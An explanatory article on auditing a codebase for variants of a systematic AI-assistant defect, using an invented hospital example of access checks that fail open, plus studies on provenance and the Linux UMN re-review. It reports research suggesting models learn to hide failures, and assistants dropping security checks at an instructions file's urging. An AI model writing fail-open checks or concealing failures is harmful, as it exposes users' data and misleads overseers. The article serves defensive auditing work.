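# Auditing a large codebase after discovering a systematic AI failure pattern

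## Why one AI-made defect suggests others

An AI coding assistant is a program that writes and edits software in response to requests in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a statistical model trained on a vast body of text and code to continue the text it receives. Veracode, a company that sells security scanners, estimates in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) that these assistants write roughly half of all new code in organisations that have adopted them.

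A mistake in code written by an AI assistant may belong to a systematic failure pattern, meaning that the assistant repeats it whenever it meets a similar task. Fixing the one line may be enough when a tired programmer made the mistake, but a systematic mistake calls for an audit of the whole codebase (all the source code behind a product). The first confirmed instance, called the seed defect, is the starting point for that audit. The audit looks for variants, which are other defects with the same root cause (the reason the code is wrong), whether or not the code looks alike.

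### Where the repetition comes from

A coding assistant writes code one fragment at a time. Its model receives a block of text, called the context, which contains the developer's request, some files from the codebase and often an instructions file of project rules that the assistant loads at the start of each task. The model uses numbers called weights to compute a probability for every possible next fragment from this text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the function is complete. The weights do not change between requests, so the model is liable to repeat a mistake after a developer fixes it, unless someone also adds the correction to the context of later requests.

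Two similar requests made a month apart go to a model with the same weights and the same instructions file. The requests usually lack the same information too. If nobody has written down what the software should do when another service doesn't respond, the model falls back on patterns in its training data and tends to produce the same behavior each time.

A model tends to repeat a defect across similar requests, but it doesn't always do so, because it usually picks each fragment of text partly by chance and small differences in wording can change the result. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) shows, across three models and five languages, that changing a single character in a request can flip the resulting code from secure to vulnerable.

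One experiment suggests that assistants' defects come mostly from the model, rather than being copied from the surrounding code. *SoK* (2025) describes how six models received identical instructions along with either vulnerable code or a patched version of it. Models given the vulnerable code were only slightly more likely to reproduce the flaw (by 1.0–5.5%, which chance could explain), against a baseline in which about 45% of outputs were vulnerable. An auditor should therefore search beyond the code near the seed.

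### How strongly errors cluster

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested repetition most directly in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*. They had six models write 1,050 programs, mainly web applications such as shops, blogs and dashboards, and looked for flaws with CodeQL and Semgrep, two static analysis tools that examine code without running it.

Kordonsky and colleagues then scored how regularly the same flaw recurred. Across programs that shared a feature, such as a login form or a file upload, the scores ranged from 31% for Grok to 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. Across rewordings of a single request, they ranged from 12% to 36%. Scores for a few features were close to 100%, and four of the six models reached 100% for account registration. For every model, recurrence was also higher between unrelated kinds of application than within one kind, which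 the researchers interpret as a sign of general coding habits. If they are right, a seed defect in a hospital's billing module is a reason to check its appointments module too.

The same researchers used this regularity to predict flaws. For each model, they built a table linking visible features to the flaws the model tended to write behind them, then tested the table on applications they hadn't used to build it. The tables correctly predicted at least one Semgrep finding in 72.5% of applications, compared with 20.3% for an equal number of random guesses. Using another model's table reduced the share of findings covered by 16.4 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the total. Some of the pattern is therefore specific to each model, but a larger part seems common to them all. Semgrep's findings are an imperfect reference, since a manual check confirmed only 74% of them, and 82% of CodeQL's,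 as insecure code.

*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar convergence among three models given identical requests for small automation tools. All three wrote email senders whose exception handlers, the code that runs when an operation fails, were too broad. Shared blind spots like this also affect whether one model can usefully check another's work.

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected 86,726 code samples that either did not compile (52,669) or crashed during testing (34,057). Seven models had written the samples in C++, C, Java and Rust as answers to 1,651 programming-contest problems. Some prompts were plain, and others asked for step-by-step reasoning. They used a language model to sort the failures into types. On 600 samples that two experts had labelled by hand, its labels matched the experts' exactly in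 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and on whether the failure was a compilation error or a crash.

A few types of error accounted for most of the failures. With the plain prompt, 56.6% of compilation errors in C++ were missing imports, where a program uses part of a library without loading it. In Java and Rust, the most common compilation error was a mismatch between the kind of value a piece of code expects and the kind it gets, at about 43% in each. The most common crash in C++, C and Java came from reaching outside the bounds of an array. In Rust, it came from numeric overflow (a result too large for the space set aside for it), which accounted for 44% of crashes. That figure is high partly because Rust's debug mode halts on overflow, whereas the other three languages carry on with a wrong number.

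Some of these errors were common in every model and others only in some. Out-of-bounds access made up between 39% and 50% of Java crashes for all seven models, but missing imports accounted for 532 of Gemini-2.0-Flash's 571 compilation errors in C++ (93.2%) and only one of GPT-oss:120b's 102. Tuning the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for code reduced the number of errors without much changing their kinds. The tuned version made 970 compilation errors in C++ and the general version made 2,486, but missing imports were a little over half of the total in both. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, however, lowered the share of missing imports in C++ from 56.6% to 40.7%.

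Veracode's figures show that security flaws cluster, though they should be read with caution because the company sells a remedy. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test in which a model completes a function from a comment and the company's own static analyser checks the result for one of four types of flaw. The requests do not mention security. In the July 2026 round, the average pass rate was 56%, but hardly any flaw type was near that average, according to Veracode. Models passed 87% of the tasks on cryptography and 83% of those on SQL injection, where an attacker's input ends up as a database command. They passed 15% on cross-site scripting, where untrusted text runs as code in a web page, and 12% on log injection, where unfiltered input reaches a log file. Pass rates also varied by language, from 63% for Python to 30% for Java in Veracode's *LLMs Are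 Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026).

Veracode (2026) reported that the average had risen to 62% by late October, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score at 73%. The improvement is hard to interpret. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the two rounds and found that cross-site scripting had risen to 18% while log injection had barely moved, at 12.6%. The number of models had also grown from 11 to 18, and the four flaw types averaged 50.4% rather than 62%, a difference Veracode does not explain. The uneven results across flaw types are more reliable than the average because they appear in both rounds and the gaps are far too wide for a change of weighting to remove.

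None of these rates can be applied directly to a particular codebase. They depend heavily on the choice of tasks, as another vendor-funded study shows. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on tests of four recent models, paid for by the security company Checkmarx. In those tests, 83% to 95% of answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the intended flaw. Veracode tested models without the tools and human review that normally accompany an assistant. Nogueira and colleagues used self-contained contest problems and mostly older models. They also excluded programs that run normally but give the wrong answer, and an access check that wrongly grants access is such a program. A seed defect is a good reason to search for variants, but an auditor can't infer from it how many the codebase contains, if any.

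### An invented example: access checks that fail open

In a fictional hospital, an AI assistant wrote most of the records service. Before showing or changing a record, the service queries a separate access-policy service, which returns "allow" or "deny" for that user, action and record. Sometimes the policy service is down or slow and no reply comes. The safe response is to refuse access, but nobody wrote that rule down, and in many places the assistant's code treats a missing reply as permission, which engineers call failing open.

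The seed defect is variant A. In Python, code inside a `try` block runs normally until something fails, at which point the matching `except` block, the exception handler, takes over. Here `policy.ask` raises an error when the policy service cannot be reached, and the handler returns `True`:

```python
def can_read_record(user, record):
    try:
        return policy.ask(user, "read", record) == "allow"
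    except PolicyServiceError:
        return True
```

In variant B the handler looks harmless, because it only writes a line to the log. The permission comes from the first line of the function, which sets `allowed` to `True` before anyone has asked:

```python
def can_export_record(user, record):
    allowed = True
    try:
        allowed = policy.ask(user, "export", record) == "allow"
    except PolicyServiceError as err:
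        log.warning("Policy service failed: %s", err)
    return allowed
```

Variant C spreads the same mistake over three files. The function that guards prescriptions looks correct by itself, since it insists on the answer "allow". When the policy service fails, however, a helper elsewhere supplies that answer from a configuration constant:

```python
# settings.py
POLICY_FALLBACK = "allow"

# policy_helpers.py
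def ask_or_default(user, action, record):
    try:
        return policy.ask(user, action, record)
    except PolicyServiceError:
        return settings.POLICY_FALLBACK

# prescriptions.py
def can_edit_prescription(user, record):
    return ask_or_default(user, "edit", record) == "allow"
```

Variant D involves no exception at all. This call gives up after two seconds and returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The caller then checks that the answer differs from "deny", and `None` does differ from "deny":

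```python
def can_view_lab_result(user, result):
    answer = policy.ask_with_timeout(user, "view", result, seconds=2)
    return answer != "deny"
```

All four functions work correctly while the policy service is up, so they will pass any test suite that never takes it down. They share a root cause but very little text, so a developer who searches for handlers that return `True` will find only A and its near-copies, and may well conclude that the job is done.

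### Precision and recall

Any method of searching produces candidates, places in the code that the method has flagged and nobody has yet confirmed or cleared. Two ratios describe how good the method is. Precision is the share of flagged places that are real defects. Recall is the share of all real defects that the search has found. Suppose the hospital's code contains 40 instances of the defect, a number that no real auditor would know in advance, and compare two searches with made-up results:

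| Search | Places flagged | Real defects among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception handlers that return `True` | 10 | 8 | 8/10 = 80% | 8/40 = 20% |
| Every function that consults the policy service | 200 | 38 | 38/200 = 19% | 38/40 = 95% |

For everyday use, most developers would prefer the search for handlers because it rarely wastes their time, and they soon start to ignore a tool that raises four false alarms for every real defect. Missed defects matter more in an audit meant to find every instance. Checking all functions that consult the policy service means reading 162 that turn out to be fine, which takes about thirteen and a half hours at five minutes each, but it also finds 30 defects that the search for handlers misses. Each of these can open patient records to the wrong person the next time the policy service goes down. Auditors notice low precision right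 away because they spend hours on false alarms, but they can't see low recall because a missed defect produces no candidate to read. Once the hospital has declared the audit finished, people also have less reason to keep looking.

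## Turning the first defect into a description that can be searched for

A search for variants needs a description of the defect that is broad enough to match code the auditor has never seen but narrow enough to exclude most healthy code. Security engineers call this search variant analysis. Menzel and Lanning warn in *Variant Analysis* that a published patch draws attackers to similar flaws, so Microsoft tries to fix those too before it releases any patch. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, asks its developers not to discuss faulty code patterns in bug reports from outsiders, because AI is very good at finding new bugs from such descriptions.

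### Widening a pattern from variant A

The security company Trail of Bits wrote *Variant Analysis* as a guide for the AI coding assistant Claude Code, but a person can also follow its five steps. The auditor states why the code is wrong, writes a pattern that matches only the first defect, decides which parts of the pattern could vary, loosens those parts one at a time, and then judges the resulting matches.

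For variant A, "the function treats a missing reply as permission" is a better description than "the handler returns `True`" because it explains why the line is wrong and covers all four variants. Developers who fix only the symptom can make things worse. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, examined 26 failed or partial security fixes in the Linux kernel. In one of them, a developer removed an assertion, a check that halts the program when something is wrong, and created a flaw that makes the kernel release the same memory twice.

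Before searching, the auditor should also list the forms the mistake could take. In an earlier version of the guide, Trail of Bits describes a searcher who looks only for code that returns "allow" when a condition is false. That searcher misses a check that compares a user's ID with the owner's ID and passes when both are empty. The hospital's list might include a handler that grants access, a permission set before the call, a fallback value in a settings file, and a comparison that only rules out "deny".

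The exact pattern for variant A is its `try` and `except` blocks, copied in full. The auditor runs it to confirm that it finds the seed. If it finds nothing, the auditor has misunderstood the bug, and every search based on that pattern will start from the wrong code. In Semgrep's notation three dots can stand for any arguments, so the first loosening looks like this:

```python
try:
    return policy.ask(...) == "allow"
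except PolicyServiceError:
    return True
```

The auditor reads every match before changing anything else. With invented counts, the hospital's search might go as follows:

| Pattern | Matches | Real defects | What the change brings in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text of variant A | 1 | 1 | The seed |
| Any arguments to `policy.ask` | 6 | 6 | Copies for other actions |
| Any statement in the `try` block that calls `policy.ask` | 8 | 8 | Copies that store the answer before returning it |
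| Any handler at all | 70 | 22 | Variant B, the helper behind variant C, and 48 harmless handlers |
| Any handler that neither returns `False` nor raises an error | 31 | 22 | Nothing new, but 39 harmless handlers drop out |

The search finds variant B only if it allows any code in the handler, because variant B's handler just writes to the log. But it then also matches every handler that correctly refuses access. Trail of Bits advises stopping when more than half the matches are noise, and in the earlier version the next step is to undo the last change and try a different one. An auditor who had loosened several parts of the search at once would not know which one had added the noise. Excluding handlers that return `False` or raise an error works well here. Nine false alarms remain, including functions that look like variant B but are safe because they start with `allowed = False`.

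Every version of this pattern contains a `try` block, so none of them finds variant D, which doesn't have one. Removing the block leaves a search for calls to `policy.ask`, but D calls `policy.ask_with_timeout`. Loosening the name as well would return all 200 functions that consult the policy service, most of them harmless. To find D without reviewing all 200, the auditor has to go back to the list of forms and write a new pattern, such as any comparison of a policy answer with `!= "deny"`.

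It is sensible to stop widening a single pattern at the limit of one half, but reaching that limit is a poor reason to end an audit. Applied strictly, the limit would rule out the search of all 200 functions, even though that search misses only two of the hospital's defects.

In the last step, triage, the auditor decides which candidates are real and how serious each one is. Trail of Bits warns against testing only ordinary cases and recommends trying missing, empty and boundary values. For the hospital, this means making the policy service fail or return nothing. Variant C should probably be fixed first, since it lets the wrong person change a prescription.

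### How variants differed from their seeds in Chromium

Variants often differ from the seed in more than wording. The best evidence comes from *Squeezing Juicy Variant Bugs Out of Modern Browsers*, which Zheng, Toffalini and colleagues presented at the WOOT security conference in August 2026. They collected 342 bug reports from October 2023 to October 2024 for which Google had paid a reward, all concerning Chromium, the open-source project behind its Chrome browser. Of these, 252 concerned memory corruption, where a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, and 32 of those were variants of a bug that someone had already reported.

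On average, those variants had been in the code for over three years before anyone reported them, compared with 347 days for the other memory bugs. The paper describes this as "2.26 times longer", which fits the averages only if it means 3.26 times as long.

Zheng and colleagues sorted the 32 by what they shared with the earlier bug. Some belong to more than one group:

- **Copied code (2 bugs).** A developer had pasted one line that reads style sheets into a second place. Both copies went on using memory that the program had already released, an error known as use-after-free.
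- **Similar caller (11 bugs).** Sibling functions do the same job with small differences. Developers corrected a method in one part of the JavaScript compiler, and a similar method in another part turned out to confuse types of object in the same way.
- **Same callee (13 bugs).** Different code calls the same dangerous function. One fix swapped the order of two calls, `Resolve` and `Init`, but a later report showed that the code after `Init` could still use an object that `Resolve` had destroyed.
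- **Same chain of callees (9 bugs).** The danger lies several calls down, and different routes lead to it. A function that fetches the drawing canvas could destroy it. One report reached that function through a class that restores the canvas, and another through a function called `WillDraw`.

People hunting for variants of a bug tend to keep looking for the kind they already know. In August 2024 someone reported an integer overflow in Chromium's graphics library. Over the next month, developers and outside researchers searched sibling classes with the same method and found four high-severity vulnerabilities, all with similar callers. Four months later the researchers' search tool, GRAPE, found another in the same chain of callees. The code added up shapes in a loop, then multiplied the total to decide how much memory to reserve. In a known bug the developer had protected only the addition,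 while in the missed variant only the multiplication was safe. A similar hunt in May 2024 found only copied code, and the variant in the chain of callees surfaced five months later.

These hunters had been told to look, since Chromium's *You've just been assigned a security bug…* asks developers to consider whether a bug they have fixed exists elsewhere. But one of its examples is to check the surrounding code, and Trail of Bits lists searching too close to the seed among the reasons hunts fail. Liu and colleagues found the same problem in Linux, where one fix covered several filesystems but omitted another, tmpfs.

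The Chromium proportions are a weak guide to other codebases. The sample contains only bugs that outsiders found and Google rewarded, so it undercounts the kinds of bugs that outsiders tend to miss. Zheng and colleagues also looked for variants only among memory bugs. They excluded 71 reports of logic bugs, the category that would include a faulty access check.

### Describing a bug in four parts

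Zheng and colleagues break each bug into four parts to make bug hunts less dependent on habit. The context is the function or class that contains the bug. The assumption is what the developer expected to be true at that point. The violation is the event that makes the assumption false, and the abuse is the later step that does harm because of the violation.

Their worked example is a list box in a PDF form. The context is the function that saves the user's selection, and the assumption is that the list box still exists while it runs. The violation is that setting the selection can trigger a script inside the PDF that destroys the list box. The abuse occurs when the function then tries to read the selected item from the destroyed list box. The researchers identified the assumption from the developer's fix, which added a check that the list box still existed. They estimate that a first-year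 doctoral student needs about five minutes to describe a bug this way and write the search patterns.

In variant A, the context is `can_read_record` and the assumption is that the policy service has answered. The violation is an error from `policy.ask`, and the abuse is the handler's `return True`. Each search uses a different part of the description:

| Part used | What the auditor looks for | Variants found |
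|---|---|---|
| Violation and abuse together | `policy.ask` with a handler that returns `True` | A and its near-copies |
| Context | Sibling functions whose names start with `can_` | A, B, C and D |
| Violation alone | Every call to `policy.ask` | A, B and C's helper |
| Callers of a function that contains the violation | Every function that calls `ask_or_default` | C |

Searching by context finds variant D, which the handler pattern would miss however much it was widened. It works because the assistant happened to name its access checks consistently, and it would miss a check called `record_is_visible`. Each search finds cases that others miss, so an auditor should run them all.

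### Extent of condition and extent of cause

Everything so far addresses only where else this faulty condition exists. An auditor should also ask what else the same cause has produced. Nuclear engineers treat these as separate inquiries, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines both in its *Supplemental Inspection Program* (2022). Extent of condition is how far the actual fault exists in other equipment, processes or human work, and extent of cause is the potential for the fault's root cause to exist there.

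The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026) illustrates the difference. Staff at a plant found a misalignment in the safety injection system, which supplies emergency cooling water. An extent-of-condition review would look for other misaligned equipment. The plant's fire protection staff noticed that their own systems used the same tagging and alignment method, so the root causes could affect them too. The plant changed its fire suppression procedure and trained the staff.

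The NRC treats whatever produced a fault as its root cause. In code, the reason a line is wrong differs from the reason an assistant wrote it, and extent of cause concerns the latter. In the hospital example, extent of condition includes every access check that fails open. Extent of cause could include code unrelated to access, such as a function that reports a medication dose as saved after the database has rejected it.

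The NRC counts something as a root cause only if the problem would not have occurred without it, correcting it prevents both this problem and similar ones, and it is specific enough to correct. The NRC also lists common errors, including causes that rename the effect and causes that are only categories. "The check fails open" renames the effect, and "AI error" is a category. "Nobody told the assistant what to do when the policy service does not respond" is a better candidate because an auditor can test it by repeating the original request with and without an instruction for that case. One attempt of each proves little because the assistant's output varies by chance.

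### What led the assistant to write it

Sometimes a single request causes the defect. If a developer wrote that doctors must never lose access to a record, the assistant may have done as it was asked. The auditor should then check other code from that conversation and any requests that reused the wording.

A line in the instructions file can affect more code, because the assistant loads the file for every task. The version history shows when someone added the line, and everything the assistant wrote while it was there is suspect. Evidence on how strongly these files shape code is mixed. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Xu and Wu found that two assistants followed an out-of-date instructions file in about 90% of choices. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026), Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller gave three assistants files that presented defensive checks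 as bad practice. Across 36 tasks in C and C++, the share of secure answers changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. The two results can both be right, because an assistant can follow a file without writing insecure code. The second study also allowed only one attempt per task, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Santos de Moura and colleagues also give auditors a reason to test what an assistant says about the instructions file rather than settle the matter by asking it. In one session, Claude Code explained that it had left out checks to follow the file, and the code was indeed insecure. But in 18 sessions an assistant described the file as an attack in its reasoning, and the code still became less secure in three of them and more secure in two.

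Other causes lie outside the repository. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in the quality of the assistant's work in spring 2026 to three product changes. One was an instruction to keep messages short, which Anthropic added on 16 April and withdrew four days later after finding that it lowered scores on one coding evaluation by 3%. Another was a bug that, from 26 March to 10 April, kept deleting the assistant's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Neither change would leave a trace in a customer's own files. An auditor who suspects such a cause has to search by date, tool version and model in every repository where people used the tool.

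Training is the broadest possible cause. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) proposes that human feedback teaches models to hide failure, because evaluators penalise a program for crashing more than for continuing with a wrong result. Parris compared 955 AI-written files with 955 human-written files, matched for language and size. A rule-based scanner found 0.435 serious problems per AI file and 0.242 per human file. The clearest difference was in exception handling, with 263 findings in the AI code and 185 in the human code. Unsupervised background tasks were more of a problem in the human code. These results fit the proposal but don't establish it, since Parris did not compare models before and after such training.

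If Parris is right, the auditor should check every place where the assistant's code could hide a failure. Parris lists 15 kinds of problem to look for, including lost audit records, services that start after a failed initialisation, and empty return values that could mean "nothing found" or "something broke", as in variant D. Text patterns will catch only some of them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classifies 170 security failures in AI-written code that had passed its tests, and the most common type was an omission. A missing check leaves no text to match, so the auditor has to search for operations that need the check.

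## Finding out which code the assistant wrote

An auditor who suspects one assistant, one version of it, or one line in its instructions file needs to identify the code written with it. This requires the code's provenance, a record of who or what wrote it, when, and with which tool. Few teams keep such a record on purpose. They mostly have traces that their tools happened to leave, and each kind of trace misses some of the assistant's code.

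### Labels in the version history

Most teams store their code in Git, which records each set of changes as a commit with an author, date and message. Some assistants commit from their own account, while others use the developer's account and add a line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the message. Searching for these accounts and lines takes seconds, so it is the natural place to start.

The labels are optional, however. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, point out that Claude Code users can replace its label with any text, and users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, can switch its label off. Labels can also be false. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that Microsoft's editor VS Code began crediting the company's assistant, Copilot, without users' permission. 3GPP, the mobile-phone standards body, corrected one such commit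 in *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, measured how much a single signal misses in an archive of more than 180 million repositories. They found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data up to October 2025, but searching for its account alone turned up only 3.3% of them. Other tools leave almost no trace in commits. In December 2024, 92,276 projects contained a configuration file for Copilot, yet fewer than 0.5% of commits showed any sign of it. A configuration file proves that a team set up the tool, but not which lines the tool wrote.

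Pull requests, in which developers ask colleagues to accept a group of commits, are another place to look. A pull request's description or the name of its branch (a separate line of work) often identifies the tool. According to Khosravani and Mockus, pull requests and commits reveal almost entirely different assistants. Searching only pull requests would miss 79% of the projects whose commits show Claude Code, while searching only commits would miss nearly every project that used OpenAI's Codex. An unlabelled pull request doesn't prove that a person wrote the code. Ghaleb's *AgenTag* (2026) reports that at least 5% of the supposedly human pull requests in one public dataset mention an AI agent in their own text.

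How often developers credit AI also varies with the tool they use. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 13,617 commits that mention AI and found that the tool was the strongest predictor of explicit credit. An auditor who counts defects by label may therefore blame one assistant for more defects only because its code is labeled more often.

### Session logs, telemetry and line-level records

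A session log records a developer's requests and the assistant's replies and edits. It is the most useful trace for an audit because it can show which request led to the defect. But the log often stays on the developer's computer and disappears with it. The tracing tool *agent-trace CLI*, for example, writes its records to the developer's home folder and adds them to the repository only if the developer shares them. Birkholz and Heldt (2026), in *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations*, propose a common format that would link such logs to the files produced in those sessions.

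Some editors also collect usage data automatically, which is called telemetry. Cursor compares committed lines with those its assistant produced and reports the share that AI wrote. According to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*, this feature is for team and enterprise customers and works only inside Cursor. Code that a developer pasted in from a chatbot would count as human-written.

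Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a shared format for all tools. Each record gives a file, a range of lines, the model, and whether the author was human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also link to the conversation behind the code. To trace a line, the auditor uses Git to find the commit that last changed it, then finds the record for that commit and file and looks for the range that contains the line. A record may also include a hash, a short code computed from the text, so that a tool can recognise lines that have moved, but changing even one character gives a different hash.

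The format is still immature. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) rated it in April as something to assess, citing early interest from teams. In November it was still at version 0.1.0 and open for comments. Cursor lets each tool decide where to store records and how to handle rewritten history. One implementation, *agentdiff 0.1.25*, gives each record its own identifier so that the record survives such rewriting. No format can recover the authorship of code written before a team installed it, and a newly discovered defect is likely to date from that period.

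### How a line loses its author

Even a correct label can become detached from the code. The command `git blame` names the commit that last changed each line, which may not be the one that introduced it. Variant A could lose its author in any of these ways:

| What happens to `can_read_record` | Where `git blame` leads afterwards |
|---|---|
| The assistant writes it and labels the commit | A commit that credits the assistant |
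| A developer squashes 12 commits into one and rewrites the message | A commit that credits only the developer |
| Someone runs a formatting tool that changes the indentation | The person who ran the tool |
| A colleague copies the function to make `can_read_referral` | The colleague, for the new copy |
| A colleague renames a variable | The colleague, for each line that contains it |

Squashing can also credit the assistant with lines that people wrote, if the developer keeps the assistant's label on the combined commit. Later edits are common, and Horikawa and colleagues cite research in which 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code had needed further changes.

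Git can help trace code that has been reformatted or moved. With the option `-w`, `git blame` ignores changes in spacing, and with `-C` it also looks for lines that came from other files. By default, `-C` needs a match of at least 40 letters and digits, so it can trace a copied function but not a lone `return True`. Neither option can restore a deleted label that marked code as the assistant's.

### Guessing authorship from the code

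Without a label, an auditor might use a statistical detector, a program trained to tell AI-written code from human code. Published accuracy figures vary widely because the detectors were tested on different tasks. Ghaleb's *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97.2%, but its detector only had to identify which of five known agents had opened a pull request. *AgenTag* scored 0.85 out of 1 at separating agents from people using only the text of the pull request, in a test with equal numbers of each.

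Horikawa and colleagues set a task much closer to an audit. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 public repositories, removed the labels, and tested detectors on repositories they had not seen in training. The best detector gave a random agent commit a higher score than a random human commit 86% of the time. Only 5.9% of the commits in the test came from agents, or 59 in every 1,000. Out of 1,000 commits, the detector would flag about 88, of which 29 came from agents and 59 did not, a precision of 33%. It would miss the other 30 agent commits. Some of the apparent false alarms may be agents' work that nobody labelled, but the researchers can't tell how many.

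Precision would be higher in the hospital, because the assistant wrote most of the code there. But assuming that the assistant wrote everything would also have higher precision there.

The detectors also relied mainly on commit messages. In a typical repository, the median message from Claude Code had 73 words and the median human message had 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human ones of similar size, a detector that saw only the code change scored 53%, where guessing gives 50%. A team that shortens its commit messages would remove most of the evidence the detectors use.

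Detectors that judge code by itself have trouble with unfamiliar material. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on solutions to programming problems. The average F1 score was 0.63 on similar code in the same languages, but only 0.20 on research code and general-purpose software in those languages. Random guessing scored 0.46 on the test as a whole. A separate test included hybrid code, which a person had written and a model had then completed or rewritten. The best detector labeled 58% of it as fully AI-written.

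Results from 2025 were similarly uneven. In *MultiAIGCD* (2025), one detector correctly classified 90% of Java samples in a test on code that Claude had corrected, but only 53% of Python samples when Llama had made the corrections. *Droid* (2025) found that most detectors struggled with code that a model had refined, and were almost useless on AI-generated code made to look human-written.

Auditors can use a detector's score to decide which unlabelled commits to read first, but not to rule any of them out. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that projects require a label and check for it automatically at each commit, though this will only help with later audits.

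### The Linux kernel's re-review of one university

The closest precedent for auditing everything from one distrusted source involved human contributors. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send flawed patches to the Linux kernel to see whether reviewers would catch them, and their paper on the experiment appeared that November. When more poor patches arrived from the university in April 2021, the senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman suspected another experiment. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) reports that he prepared to revert 190 commits from the university's addresses and set aside another 68 that needed checking by hand.

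The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board explained in its *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) that the university's email address did not reliably identify the research group's commits. The address matched nine commits from before the group existed, some from 2006. It missed dozens that one member had sent from a personal account, as well as other members' work from earlier or later jobs. The board therefore searched for ten addresses, including two that belonged to the invented contributors. It also looked for commits in which outsiders fixed the group's work.

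In all, developers re-reviewed 435 commits:

| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but others had already fixed or reverted them | 25 |
| No longer relevant because the code had gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

The board thanked 85 developers for this work and published its report two weeks after the first batch of reverts. Reviewers had caught or ignored all the invalid patches in the 2020 experiment, so the mistakes the re-review found were ordinary ones. One of the 39 commits was valid, but the board removed it because the author had used a false name.

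Kernel developers and onlookers disagreed about whether to revert suspicious patches before reviewing them. In the discussion under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader argued that a project should revert everything suspicious until someone clears it, because users' safety comes first. Another replied that nobody could blindly revert 400 patches. Most were bug fixes, so reverting a correct one would bring a bug back. A third reader complained that Kroah-Hartman had dumped extra work on maintainers without consulting them.

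The wording of the message also drew criticism. In a reply to the report on the kernel's mailing list, Machek (2021) objected that Kroah-Hartman had described commits from the university as sent in bad faith, although only the 2020 experiment was deceptive. Cook (2021), a board member, agreed that the message should have separated deliberate flaws from honest mistakes, but defended the re-review as due diligence.

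The reverts went through normal review. Ted Ts'o, another board member, explained in the LWN discussion that Kroah-Hartman dropped a revert whenever reviewers found the original commit valid. Otherwise the revert stayed, with a correct fix added where the code needed one. Sharma reports in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* that the final set contained 37 reverts.

Even then the list of contributors was incomplete. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota named a missing address, which a visiting student had used to send four patches. Maintainers had accepted none of them, so the omission did no harm. But the board had worked from ten addresses and public records for two weeks without finding the missing address, and learned of it only because the people under suspicion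 cooperated.

### Where an AI assistant differs

The biggest difference is volume. The kernel's reviewers each handled about five commits in two weeks, alongside their other work. If the hospital's assistant had made 6,000 commits, five developers would need about nine years to review them at that pace. In the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues studied, the share of commits labelled as Claude Code's grew from 0.3% to 10.8% in little more than a year, and those were established public projects rather than a new service that an assistant mostly wrote.

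Reverting is also harder. Developers can usually revert a kernel bug fix and restore the earlier code, but other code in the hospital's service depends on the access checks. Removing `can_read_record` would either break the page that shows a record or leave it with no check.

If an assistant works through its users' accounts, developers can't find its code by searching for its email address, and they can't rely on it to list what it wrote. But the hospital has an advantage over the kernel developers, who had to look for any flaw at all. The hospital starts with a known defect and can search all its code for variants, whoever wrote them.

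### Testing whether the assistant is the cause

The kernel re-review also lacked a comparison group. Developers found that 39 of 435 commits, about 9%, needed fixing, but nobody re-reviewed similar commits from other contributors, so it's unclear whether the university's work was worse than average. Raw bug counts also mislead unless they are compared with how much code each contributor wrote. Qu (2026) found that Intel had contributed more bugs to the kernel than any other organisation because it had contributed the most code.

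An auditor should therefore compare rates, and count only code where the defect could occur. For the hospital, that means the 200 functions that consult the policy service, where a full reading found 38 defects. With an invented split by author and type of record, the results might look like this:

| Type of record | Attributed to the assistant | Unattributed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 29 defects in 90 functions (32%) | 6 in 20 (30%) |
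| Billing | 1 in 30 (3%) | 2 in 60 (3%) |
| All | 30 in 120 (25%) | 8 in 80 (10%) |

Within each type of record, the assistant's defect rate is almost the same as the other group's. Its overall rate, in the bottom row, is two and a half times as high because it wrote most of the clinical checks, where the defect is common in both groups. Chance alone would produce an overall gap that wide only about 1% of the time, but the gap is not evidence that the assistant writes worse checks of the same type. Perhaps the billing team had a template that refused access on failure and the clinical team had none. In that case, the missing template is the cause, and replacing the assistant would not help.

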